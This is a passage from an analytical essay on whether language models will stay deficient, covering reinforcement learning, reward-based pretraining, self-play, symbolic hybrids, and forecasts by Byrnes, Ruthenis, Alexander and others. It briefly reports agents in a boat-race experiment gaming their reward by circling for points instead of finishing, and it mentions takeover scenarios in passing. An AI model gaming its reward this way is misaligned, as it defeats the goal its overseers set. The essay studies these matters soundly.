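Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student David Silver want machines to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto described a method, temporal difference learning, in which surprise acts as the error signal. If $V(s)$ is the expected future reward in situation $s$, and the agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$, it makes the update

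$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose a chess program gives itself a 70% chance of winning, and after its opponent's reply thinks the chance is 40%. With $\alpha$ = 0.1 and no discount, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 67%. Nobody had to tell it that it had misjudged the position, and the correction lasts.

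Silver's AlphaZero (2017) is the best example of what learning from experience can achieve. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned to imitate human Go players and then improved by reinforcement learning. AlphaZero started from random play, used no human games, and beat the strongest specialised programs at chess, shogi and Go. It played about 44 million games to master chess, so it used experience no more efficiently than Waymo's system.

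It could play so many games because the rules gave it a perfect simulator and every game had a clear result. A company that wants to "launch in a new market" has neither. It can't replay the year with a different price, and if sales rise, it is hard to tell which of its many decisions caused the increase. A stand-in reward can also be wrong. In an early OpenAI experiment described in Transformer, agents in a boat race earned points for hitting targets, so they circled to collect points and never finished the race. Nothing in their training marked this as an error, because the reward was the only measure of success.

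Silver and Sutton have suggested basing rewards on measurable consequences, such as a person's heart rate and sleep when the goal is fitness. Such rewards cover more of life than board games do, but somebody still has to choose the measurements and notice when they are misleading. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and has no product yet. The company is betting that the strategy for learning will carry over from one field to another, even though the tricks learned in chess won't.

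### Rewarding reasoning from the start

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, apply the lesson of AlphaZero to language models. They think next-token training teaches shortcuts that later reinforcement learning can't fully escape. A model that sees many sums, for instance, can learn that an equals sign follows the second number without learning to add.

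Han and colleagues tried to separate reasoning from recall by giving language models easy tasks in two deliberately awkward programming languages. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a tape and change the numbers on it. In Befunge, the program runs up, down and sideways across a grid. The prompt explained each language's rules and gave examples. OpenAI's o1, the only model they tested that had extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, copied a five-character string in Brainfuck 95% of the time but sorted five items only 1% of the time. GPT-4o scored zero on both tasks. In Befunge, every model scored zero on the Fibonacci and factorial problems, except one that scored 2% on one of them.

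A larger test, *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), found the same gap in newer models. The best result was 11.2% in one of the strange languages, compared with 100% for the same problems in Python. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let agents run their code and see the results. Across four languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%.

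In the two hardest languages, Brainfuck and Befunge, the agents often solved problems by writing Python programs that generated the code. In one case, Opus wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck that passed. When the researchers banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

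Han could call avoiding Brainfuck a failure to transfer reasoning to it, although a human programmer would probably avoid it too, and the agents had to understand the language well enough to generate it. Written advice based on the stronger agents' methods didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. A small library of working code raised its score to 64. The advice's failure fits Byrnes's doubts about notes, but the library was also text in files, and it helped without any change to the model's weights.

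Han and colleagues use two experiments to argue for starting with reward. On a small Go board, a program trained only by reward won 66% of its games against one that had first imitated experts, and 92% when a stronger penalty kept the second program closer to its imitation. They accept that without the penalty both could eventually play equally well, so the experiment is mainly evidence against the penalty. In the second experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to recognise perpendicular vectors. Reward alone raised its test score from 89% to 93%, whereas fine-tuning on answers and then training with reward lowered it to 80%. But the model that scored higher had already been through next-token pretraining, so this is evidence against training on bare answers.

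### A curriculum without human text

A model can't skip text prediction and learn language by random exploration, because it would almost never find a correct answer. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, the chance of hitting one particular ten-token answer at random is about one in $10^{46}$. With ten symbols and a five-symbol answer, it is one in 100,000, which a computer can manage. Han and colleagues therefore suggest starting with logic games that use few symbols and randomly generated rules, then gradually adding symbols and difficulty. They propose keeping the network's middle layers, where they expect general reasoning to develop, and retraining the outer layers for language. The model would also have a small context window and learn through rewards when to read from and write to a separate memory.

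They haven't built this, and they concede that skills from badly chosen games may not transfer. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) have built something close to the first stage in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. One network writes small computer programs, and another learns to predict what they output. Cowsik and colleagues reward the writer for programs that teach the learner more of the kind of thing it has recently been able to learn. Rewarding it for hard-to-predict outputs would favor random noise, which is the hardest to predict. As computation increased, the learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images and speech, though it had never trained on any.

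That is striking evidence that some useful structure doesn't depend on human data. But predicting text somewhat better falls far short of understanding it, and self-play can't teach facts about the world, such as the capital of France. The learner is also an ordinary autoregressive transformer trained with next-token loss, so the experiment still relies on token prediction even though it gives up human text.

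Another approach still trains on text but introduces rewards earlier. *RLP* (2025) has a model write a thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text, then rewards it according to how much the thought improved the prediction. If the thought raises the correct token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. The method outperformed ordinary pretraining that used the same amount of computation. It gives the model early practice at useful reasoning, as Han and colleagues want, without requiring every task to have a clear winner or loser.

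### A brain-like learner

Byrnes expects that whatever replaces language models will work more like the brain. In his account, the cortex and some other regions start out knowing almost nothing and learn throughout life. Older regions whose behavior is mostly inborn, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply drives like hunger, pain and curiosity. The learned part builds a world model by predicting what it will sense next, and uses that model to think of plans. Other learned circuits estimate how good each plan's outcome would be according to the inborn drives. For example, someone who thinks of walking to the shop without a coat imagines the cold and switches to another plan.

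Such a system could correct itself in several ways. A wrong prediction would change its world model, a disappointing result would change its estimates, and an unfavorable estimate would stop a plan before the system acted on it. The changes to the world model and the estimates would last, and Byrnes argues that models with frozen weights lack this kind of lasting change.

Engineers call this model-based reinforcement learning, and parts of it exist. People gave AlphaZero the rules, but it learned to estimate how good a position was. V-JEPA 2 learned to predict the effects of its actions, though people supplied the goal and the measure of success. Nobody has combined the parts into a system with anything like general ability. The human brain proves that some design of this kind can work, but other kinds might work too.

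A system built on something other than text prediction might also be harder to make safe. Marblestone argues that models trained on human writing pick up a rough version of human values, whereas a system that learns only from its own experience has no such starting point. He thinks a neuroscience-based approach "might be pretty dangerous".

### Adding symbols to a language model

Yuan Cao thinks a fixed network is limited in what it can invent. He told the publication Transformer that a language model is like "a very, very dense net", which always has some small holes however tightly it is woven. He believes people keep revising a graph of concepts and can add new ones. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines a language model with a symbolic system that manipulates explicit concepts and rules.

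Explicit rules make some errors easy to catch. If a system has recorded that all mammals breathe air and that whales are mammals, a claim that whales breathe water contradicts them, and a program can find the conflict without judging how plausible the sentence sounds. Correcting one entry also corrects every conclusion that depends on it. But much of what people know doesn't fit into rules. A doctor, for example, may recognise an infection without being able to say how. The hand-built expert systems of the 1970s failed for this reason.

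The company's main demonstration is modest. When asked for a printable sheet that was strong, flexible and light, its system proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar design. Scientists had already been publishing such designs for decades.

The Riemann proof is much better evidence for combining language models with symbols, since Lean provides the kind of explicit rules Cao argues are needed. But Lean doesn't provide the ideas, so the new construction in the Unique Games proof counts against Cao's claim that a language model alone can't invent anything truly new.

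### Maps inside text predictors

A language model might not need a separate world model if it builds one for itself. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model's internal activity came to represent the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the model's next moves changed to suit the new position, so it was using the representation to choose moves. Later work found a simpler code, in which each square was represented as the current player's or the opponent's.

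Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave almost flawless routes, but the map implied by those routes was full of impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%. The models could follow familiar routes but often couldn't recover from a detour, which is when an accurate map matters most.

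Models trained on random wandering formed more accurate maps than models trained on efficient journeys, probably because they had seen more wrong turns and what followed them. This fits the earlier point that finished text leaves out failed attempts. Both studies used small models on a single task, so we can't infer from them how accurate a frontier model's world model is. They do show that next-token training can produce a usable world model but doesn't guarantee one, and the tipped cups show the same for JEPA.

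### What the alternatives borrow

On general tasks, the alternatives are far behind language models. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that current systems are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to OpenAI's 2019 model. Catching up would take far more data. The most useful kind is first-person video of ordinary chores, which is so scarce that companies pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Because the alternatives are at such an early stage, nobody can yet test LeCun's or Silver's main prediction. The gap doesn't prove the alternatives wrong, since language models had also achieved little at that stage.

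Several of them also keep a language model, or large parts of one. World Labs trained Atlas on text as well as images and video, and calls it an autoregressive diffusion transformer. Cao's system needs a language model to propose ideas. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos, and the combined system scored 84% on one test of perception. They also suggest giving the robot its goals in words instead of images, since people rarely have a photograph of the result they want.

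## The forecast that language models keep improving but stay deficient

None of these alternatives is ready to replace language models, so it matters how far language models themselves can improve. In the LessWrong post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Byrnes discussed his view that they will level off before they transform the world. In June 2026 he added a note basically standing by the post but withdrawing the word "plateau". He now forecasts that language models may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, and that they can't radically change the world without those other abilities.

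Byrnes's forecast covers language models developed with all of today's methods, even with far more RLVR, larger networks and longer reasoning. He thinks one lasting weakness is that they will always be worse than people at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI. He expects them to help with that research only as shared software tools already do.

Powerful AI could still arrive soon even if this forecast is right. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that ten or twenty years is more than enough time for people to invent and refine another technique, and that with better algorithms the computing power behind GPT-4, or much less, would probably be enough. A footnote to his post gives a weaker version of the claim, in which language models do improve at the crucial things, but so slowly that another approach produces powerful AI first.

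### Chess engines and averages

Byrnes compares language models to Stockfish, a chess program. Version 18 easily beats version 17, which easily beats version 16, but nobody expects any of them to take over the world. On a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, Stockfish would get stuck at 50%.

The combined score is misleading in two ways. While the program is learning to solve the puzzles, its score rises and looks like general progress. Once it can solve them all, the score stops rising even though the program keeps getting better at chess. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of general intelligence has the first problem, since a model that was perfect at nine of the definition's ten abilities but couldn't store any new memories would score 90%.

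An ordinary average makes sense if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. In many jobs it can't. Suppose a job needs ten abilities for equal amounts of time, and a worker with half the normal ability takes twice as long over that part. The worker's speed on the whole job is then the harmonic mean of the abilities $a_i$:

$$H = \frac{10}{\sum_i 1/a_i}$$

If nine of the abilities are at the human level, the tenth has these effects:

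| Level of the tenth ability | Ordinary average | Speed on the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 1% | 90% | 9% |

The ordinary average falls by about one point between the last two rows, while the worker becomes nearly six times slower. The average score on a benchmark of many tasks could therefore rise for years without showing whether such a weakness had gone away.

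### The part that stays slow

A small weakness can also limit what a model adds to other people's work. If a share $s$ of a job can't be sped up and the rest goes $k$ times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

If a tenth of the job stays at its old pace, making the rest ten times faster makes the whole job 5.3 times faster. Making the rest a hundred times faster raises that to 9.2, and even an infinitely fast model can't make the whole job more than ten times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

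For most work, the share that AI can't speed up may be far larger than a tenth. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, argues that models exploit loose instructions, so somebody has to specify a task exactly or check the result by hand. Few experts can write an exact specification, and people can't read as fast as models write. Chip design already works this way, and Kruer says a typical processor project has about three specification and validation engineers for every designer, while five to one isn't unheard of. If AI did all the designing instantly but none of the specification or validation, the same staff would get through only 1.33 times as much work at three to one, and 1.2 times as much at five to one.

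Kruer calls problems like Navier–Stokes the best possible case for AI agents, because mathematicians had already spent decades checking the statement. That seems right, but the chip figures depend on models being unable to take over much of the specifying and validating. Models already do some of this work. Claude helped check the Riemann proof, and other models found bugs in proof checkers. Kruer also points out that software firms still hire weak programmers who would score far below the models on current benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the benchmarks don't measure something employers pay for, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because companies take time to reorganise.

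A limit of ten also allows a very large gain, since output per worker takes about 116 years to rise tenfold at 2% growth a year. Language models could stay deficient in Byrnes's sense and still change the economy greatly, as long as people did the remaining tenth of the work.

### Ruthenis's four scenarios

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher who writes on LessWrong, expressed the dispute as probabilities in October 2025. He thinks language models are "sleepwalking", meaning that they respond to a blend of similar problems from their training and never quite engage with the problem in front of them.

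| Scenario | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Already awake | Today's models are generally intelligent and improve steadily into superintelligence | 5% |
| Impending awakening | Models become generally intelligent at some point, quite suddenly | 10% |
| Sleepwalking singularity | They never do, but they automate their own development anyway | 5% |
| Dead to the world | They never do, and people continue to set the pace of research | 80% |

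The 80% also covers milder versions of the sleepwalking singularity, in which models automate their own development but the result is disappointing. Language models improve but stay deficient in both of the last two rows, so Ruthenis gave that forecast 85% in total.

The sleepwalking singularity is the extreme version of this forecast. Models might succeed half the time at any familiar type of task, even one that would take a person a thousand years, and still get 9.9 − 9.11 wrong. They could reach that point without good judgement because progress in AI research can be measured. The software can check whether the loss went down, discard failed attempts and try again. Ruthenis would bet against such a system being able to kill everyone, but could imagine it, since defeating humanity might not take any new ideas.

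Ruthenis expected models to be able to automate formal mathematics in all four scenarios. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once, so they often have to invent a concept before a hard problem becomes manageable. A model that has a long context window and knows a vast number of theorems may reach the same proof without inventing one. On this view, a model could become superhuman at deciding whether a precisely stated theorem is true but remain hopeless at inventing category theory, which is a different kind of task.

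### How the predictions have fared

The proofs of 2026 are therefore consistent with what Ruthenis wrote in October 2025, but not with what he wrote earlier that year. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he expected that longer reasoning would not solve mathematics and admitted that, if it did, this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". By October he no longer treated mathematics as a threat to the forecast. He changed his view after the Olympiad medals but well before AI settled any of the most famous open problems, so the change wasn't an excuse for those results. It did mean that the one result he had singled out as able to overturn his forecast no longer counted against it.

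| Ruthenis's prediction | Made | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning won't solve mathematics | Early 2025 | Wrong for many precisely stated problems |
| Reports of AI innovating on its own will prove misleading | Early 2025 | Wrong in mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning won't carry over to work that is hard to check | Early 2025 | Partly right: no model met Epoch's employee standard, but scores rose fast |
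| Rival views will lose their credibility by the end of 2025 | Early 2025 | Doubtful: in October, Ruthenis still gave them 20% |
| Models can automate formal mathematics without general intelligence | October 2025 | Well on the way to automation; people dispute the rest |
| Someone will find a different approach within about 5 to 15 years | Early 2025 | Not yet due |

In October 2025 Ruthenis also wrote that no model had yet done anything innovative. If that is a claim about what models can do, the strange new code in the Unique Games proof is evidence against it. His distinction between proving and inventing has held up better. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an essay quoted in Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), finds "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt had suggested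 something similar in early 2026, in Epoch AI's interview *Daniel Litt: AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. The interview also discussed whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem. AI has now solved one, though its mathematical ability is still jagged.

Research on AI itself is a more direct test of "dead to the world". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. Patel reports that it concluded the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for most of the difference. Ruthenis had allowed that models might greatly speed up research without being able to run it. By Amdahl's law, a doubling shows only that the share of the work that AI cannot speed up is at most half. Nobody has measured a speed-up of more than tenfold,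 which would show that this share is below a tenth.

The result should still lower Ruthenis's confidence somewhat. His 80% is odds of four to one. If a doubling by late 2026 was two and a half times as likely under the other scenarios (an invented figure), the odds fall to 1.6 to one, or 62%. The mathematical results shouldn't move the October forecast much, because it allowed for them in every scenario.

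Harth's forecast is harder to judge. In early 2025 Harth thought human-level AI was unlikely within ten years, and more than eight of those years remain. Harth argued that models produce thoughts far better than they assess them, which suggests that their reasoning would break down in long arguments, yet the proofs of 2026 are very long arguments. Harth could answer that Lean assessed the proofs, and that progress has indeed been fastest where a program can do the assessing. But developers can also train models best where a program can grade their work, so progress would be fastest there even if models could assess their own thoughts well.

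### How long until another approach?

The forecast matters less if something better than language models will soon exist. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even someone who thinks general intelligence requires a discovery as large as the transformer should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three years.

The figure comes from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which the longer something has already lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the wait. Let the whole wait between two discoveries be $T$ years, of which $t$ have passed. If now is a random moment, the fraction $t/T$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. More than $r$ years remain if $T$ is greater than $t + r$, which means that $t/T$ is less than $t/(t+r)$. So

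$$P(\text{more than } r \text{ years remain}) = \frac{t}{t+r}$$

The transformer appeared nine years ago. If we set the formula equal to 75%, we get $r = t/3$, so the next discovery has a 25% chance of arriving within three years.

| Last discovery | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

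The arithmetic is correct, but the same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years. It also depends entirely on the random-moment assumption, which we have no particular reason to believe. Ruthenis thinks the chance of a theoretical breakthrough next year is the same however long ago the last one came. If so, we need the average rate of breakthroughs, which we can estimate from Alexander's own list of landmarks. The list runs from neural networks in the 1950s through the multi-layer perceptron (1967), deep learning and the transformer to chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and written reasoning (2024).

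| Discoveries counted | Average gap | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1967, 2010 and 2017, starting from the mid-1950s | 24 years | 12% |
| 2017 only, starting from 2010 | 16 years | 17% |
| 2017, 2022 and 2024, starting from 2010 | 5 years | 43% |

Alexander's 25% falls in the middle of this range. The estimate depends mostly on how large the missing discovery is, which the two sides disagree about. If it is only as large as written reasoning, it could come very soon. But a discovery of the right size might not supply what language models lack. If only half of such discoveries would, 25% becomes about 12%.

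Alexander considers two objections. Later discoveries may be harder because researchers make the easy ones first, but the number of AI researchers has grown extremely fast and AI is starting to help them. It also took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. Ruthenis is less sure about the second point and thinks a major change to architecture and training would take at least five years to develop. Although he is bearish about language models, he considers ten years an implausibly long wait for the breakthrough that will replace them, whereas Lindy's law, the rule Alexander uses, gives a 47% chance of a longer wait.

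Alexander also argues that the big laboratories won't risk an alternative as long as extra scale keeps producing better language models. If scaling stops working, he says, they will try the proposals they already have and carry on from there, so progress will continue at about the same rate. But in Byrnes's scenario, scores and revenue keep rising while the important deficiency remains, so the laboratories see no reason to switch. By Alexander's own reasoning, that could make the deficiency last longer. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are looking for alternatives anyway.

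### Could language models find their own replacement?

Patel thinks they could. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a good question or a new concept can be worth more to them than a proof. AI laboratories mainly want a recipe that trains better models, and Patel says they have made fifteen years of progress without much new theory. The models' strength in mathematics was roughly that they persistently tried one idea after another and borrowed from neighbouring fields. Patel also cites the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because many already knew about attention. If the next discovery is also a new combination of known parts, a model wouldn't need the ability that Byrnes thinks it lacks.

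The right parts are easy to pick out in hindsight, though. A search would also have to test all the combinations that don't work, which is slow. Training the Olmo model took nearly 2,900 times as long as one program took to check the Riemann proof. Researchers mostly test on small models, but what works in a small model can fail in a large one.

A more serious difficulty is that automated research improves whatever the researchers measure. If the missing ability is lasting learning on the job, the usual loss and benchmark scores barely reflect it, as Asawa has complained. A search guided by those scores could produce steadily better language models and still miss the change needed for lasting learning. Researchers would first have to build a good test of learning over months. That seems quite achievable, and perhaps models could help with it, but it is a different task from improving a score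 on an existing measure.

Patel accepts much of Byrnes's description of current models but disagrees about how long it will stay true. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive, and that it is naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work.

Reaching general intelligence may also not depend on a single discovery. When Byrnes restated his view in June 2026, one commenter agreed that current models are poor at inventing new kinds of AI but saw a "smooth-ish path" from them to dangerous general intelligence, which companies could follow over several years. Another suspected that one major ingredient was missing, but thought that people would find it quickly and that a model like Claude Fable with its weaknesses fixed would already be a weak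 superintelligence. Dubois similarly argues that there is a continuous path from language models to JEPA.

The memory methods described earlier give this view some support. Adapters, memory networks that change during use and frequent retraining each alter only part of the system, and developers can add them one at a time. But these steps may not lead to human-like general intelligence. Stockfish has also improved in small steps, and no number of them will enable it to answer sports trivia questions. Gradual progress would be enough only if each change reduced the crucial weakness itself, and so far researchers have much stronger evidence of this for retaining lessons than for forming new concepts.

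### What forecasters expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large society of AI researchers, published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question was about scaling, so someone could agree with the majority and still expect a modified language model to succeed. The survey came before almost everything in the table of predictions above.

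Individual forecasts from late 2026 are generally much bolder.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
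| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), and Christiano's come from *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Byrnes gave a vaguer guess in June, that powerful AI of a new kind is probably 5 to 25 years away but could be nearer or further.

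Patel's forecast has changed the most. In an undated interview on the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave a 60% chance of general intelligence by 2040. Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but changed that view over about three months, largely because of results in mathematics. Those results can change a forecast this much for someone who thinks AI research resembles proving theorems, but they give much less reason to change it to someone who agrees with Ruthenis that mathematics is a special case.

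These forecasts come from a handful of people who discuss AI in public, so they don't show what most researchers think. They also concern different events. Erdil can give an intelligence explosion a 20% chance and still have a median of 2040 for full automation, because full automation could arrive without an intelligence explosion. But all the forecasts conflict to some degree with the prediction that language models will stay deficient for a long time with nothing replacing them, since even Erdil's median is only 14 years away.

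### Could anything refute the forecast?

The claim that language models will always be bad at something important can never be proved true, and a defender can protect it from being proved false by changing what that something is. One LessWrong writer predicted in 2025 that AI still wouldn't make important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". A commenter objected that the phrase means little for a system that always draws its words at random. Elsewhere, someone asked another sceptic to name an achievement that would shorten his estimate. He answered that a model would have to understand things deeply, for example by finding new analogies and reshaping an idea to fit new facts, but he also expected people to show him analogies that wouldn't impress him. He may well be right about what understanding involves, but his answer leaves him to judge whether a model has achieved it.

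Byrnes's position has a similar problem, because other people can't test all of his argument. He has published parts of it, such as the linear algebra test, but has withheld the rest for an unusual and responsible reason. In the 2023 post he explained that his ideas about what powerful AI requires would, if correct, help people to build it sooner.

Ruthenis grants that the next model may fix any particular failure, but says the general type persists, citing the simple tricks that each new release falls for. Examples alone can't establish this. If a model failed one simple question in 10,000 and a million people each tried a different one, they would find about 100 failures. If the model became ten times more reliable, they would still find about ten, which is enough for an article. A fair test would have people write a new set of questions for each release, using the same method each time,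 and compare the failure rates. A falling rate would mean that the weakness was going away, even if the remaining failures looked just as silly.

Supporters of language models can also change what they count as one. If a future model updates its weights every night and learns a job as a person does, they will probably call it a language model, while Byrnes's side will call it the new approach they predicted. In one LessWrong debate, a participant who thought long-term memory and continual learning were the main gaps conceded that a system with both might not count as a language model. The only way to avoid this argument is to describe the system in advance, for example as one that generates text autoregressively and keeps its weights fixed during use.

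Several observations would then help to decide the matter:

| Test | Result against the forecast | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model textbooks on a field removed from its training | It masters the field by reading and taking notes | Only further training works, even for the largest models |
| Run it on one research programme for months | Later results build on concepts it introduced earlier | Progress stalls as its own concepts pile up |
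| Allow more time on hard tasks, with no checker | Its success rate keeps rising | Success levels off early |
| Let it choose its own mathematical questions | Mathematicians take up its definitions and problems | It contributes mainly by solving problems that people pose |
| Have it play new video games | It finishes them without special training | It needs training for each type of game |

The third test comes from a comparison by the writer Gwern. People who fail at a task in four hours often succeed when given two days, because they learn from their failures, whereas the models Gwern discussed seemed to stop making progress. The test has to leave out the checker because repeated guessing with one raises the success rate even if the model learns nothing.

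The last test is Erdil's forecast that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The games are a good test only if AI developers don't train their models on them first. A model that finished a long, strange game released after its training ended would have had to learn the rules, remember what it had tried and recover from its own bad decisions.

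These tests could settle a forecast with a deadline, though not a claim that language models will always be deficient. One such forecast is that before 2030 no model with fixed weights will master a field removed from its training data by using textbooks alone. Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra is already close to this, and a developer willing to train a large model on filtered text could start testing it now.
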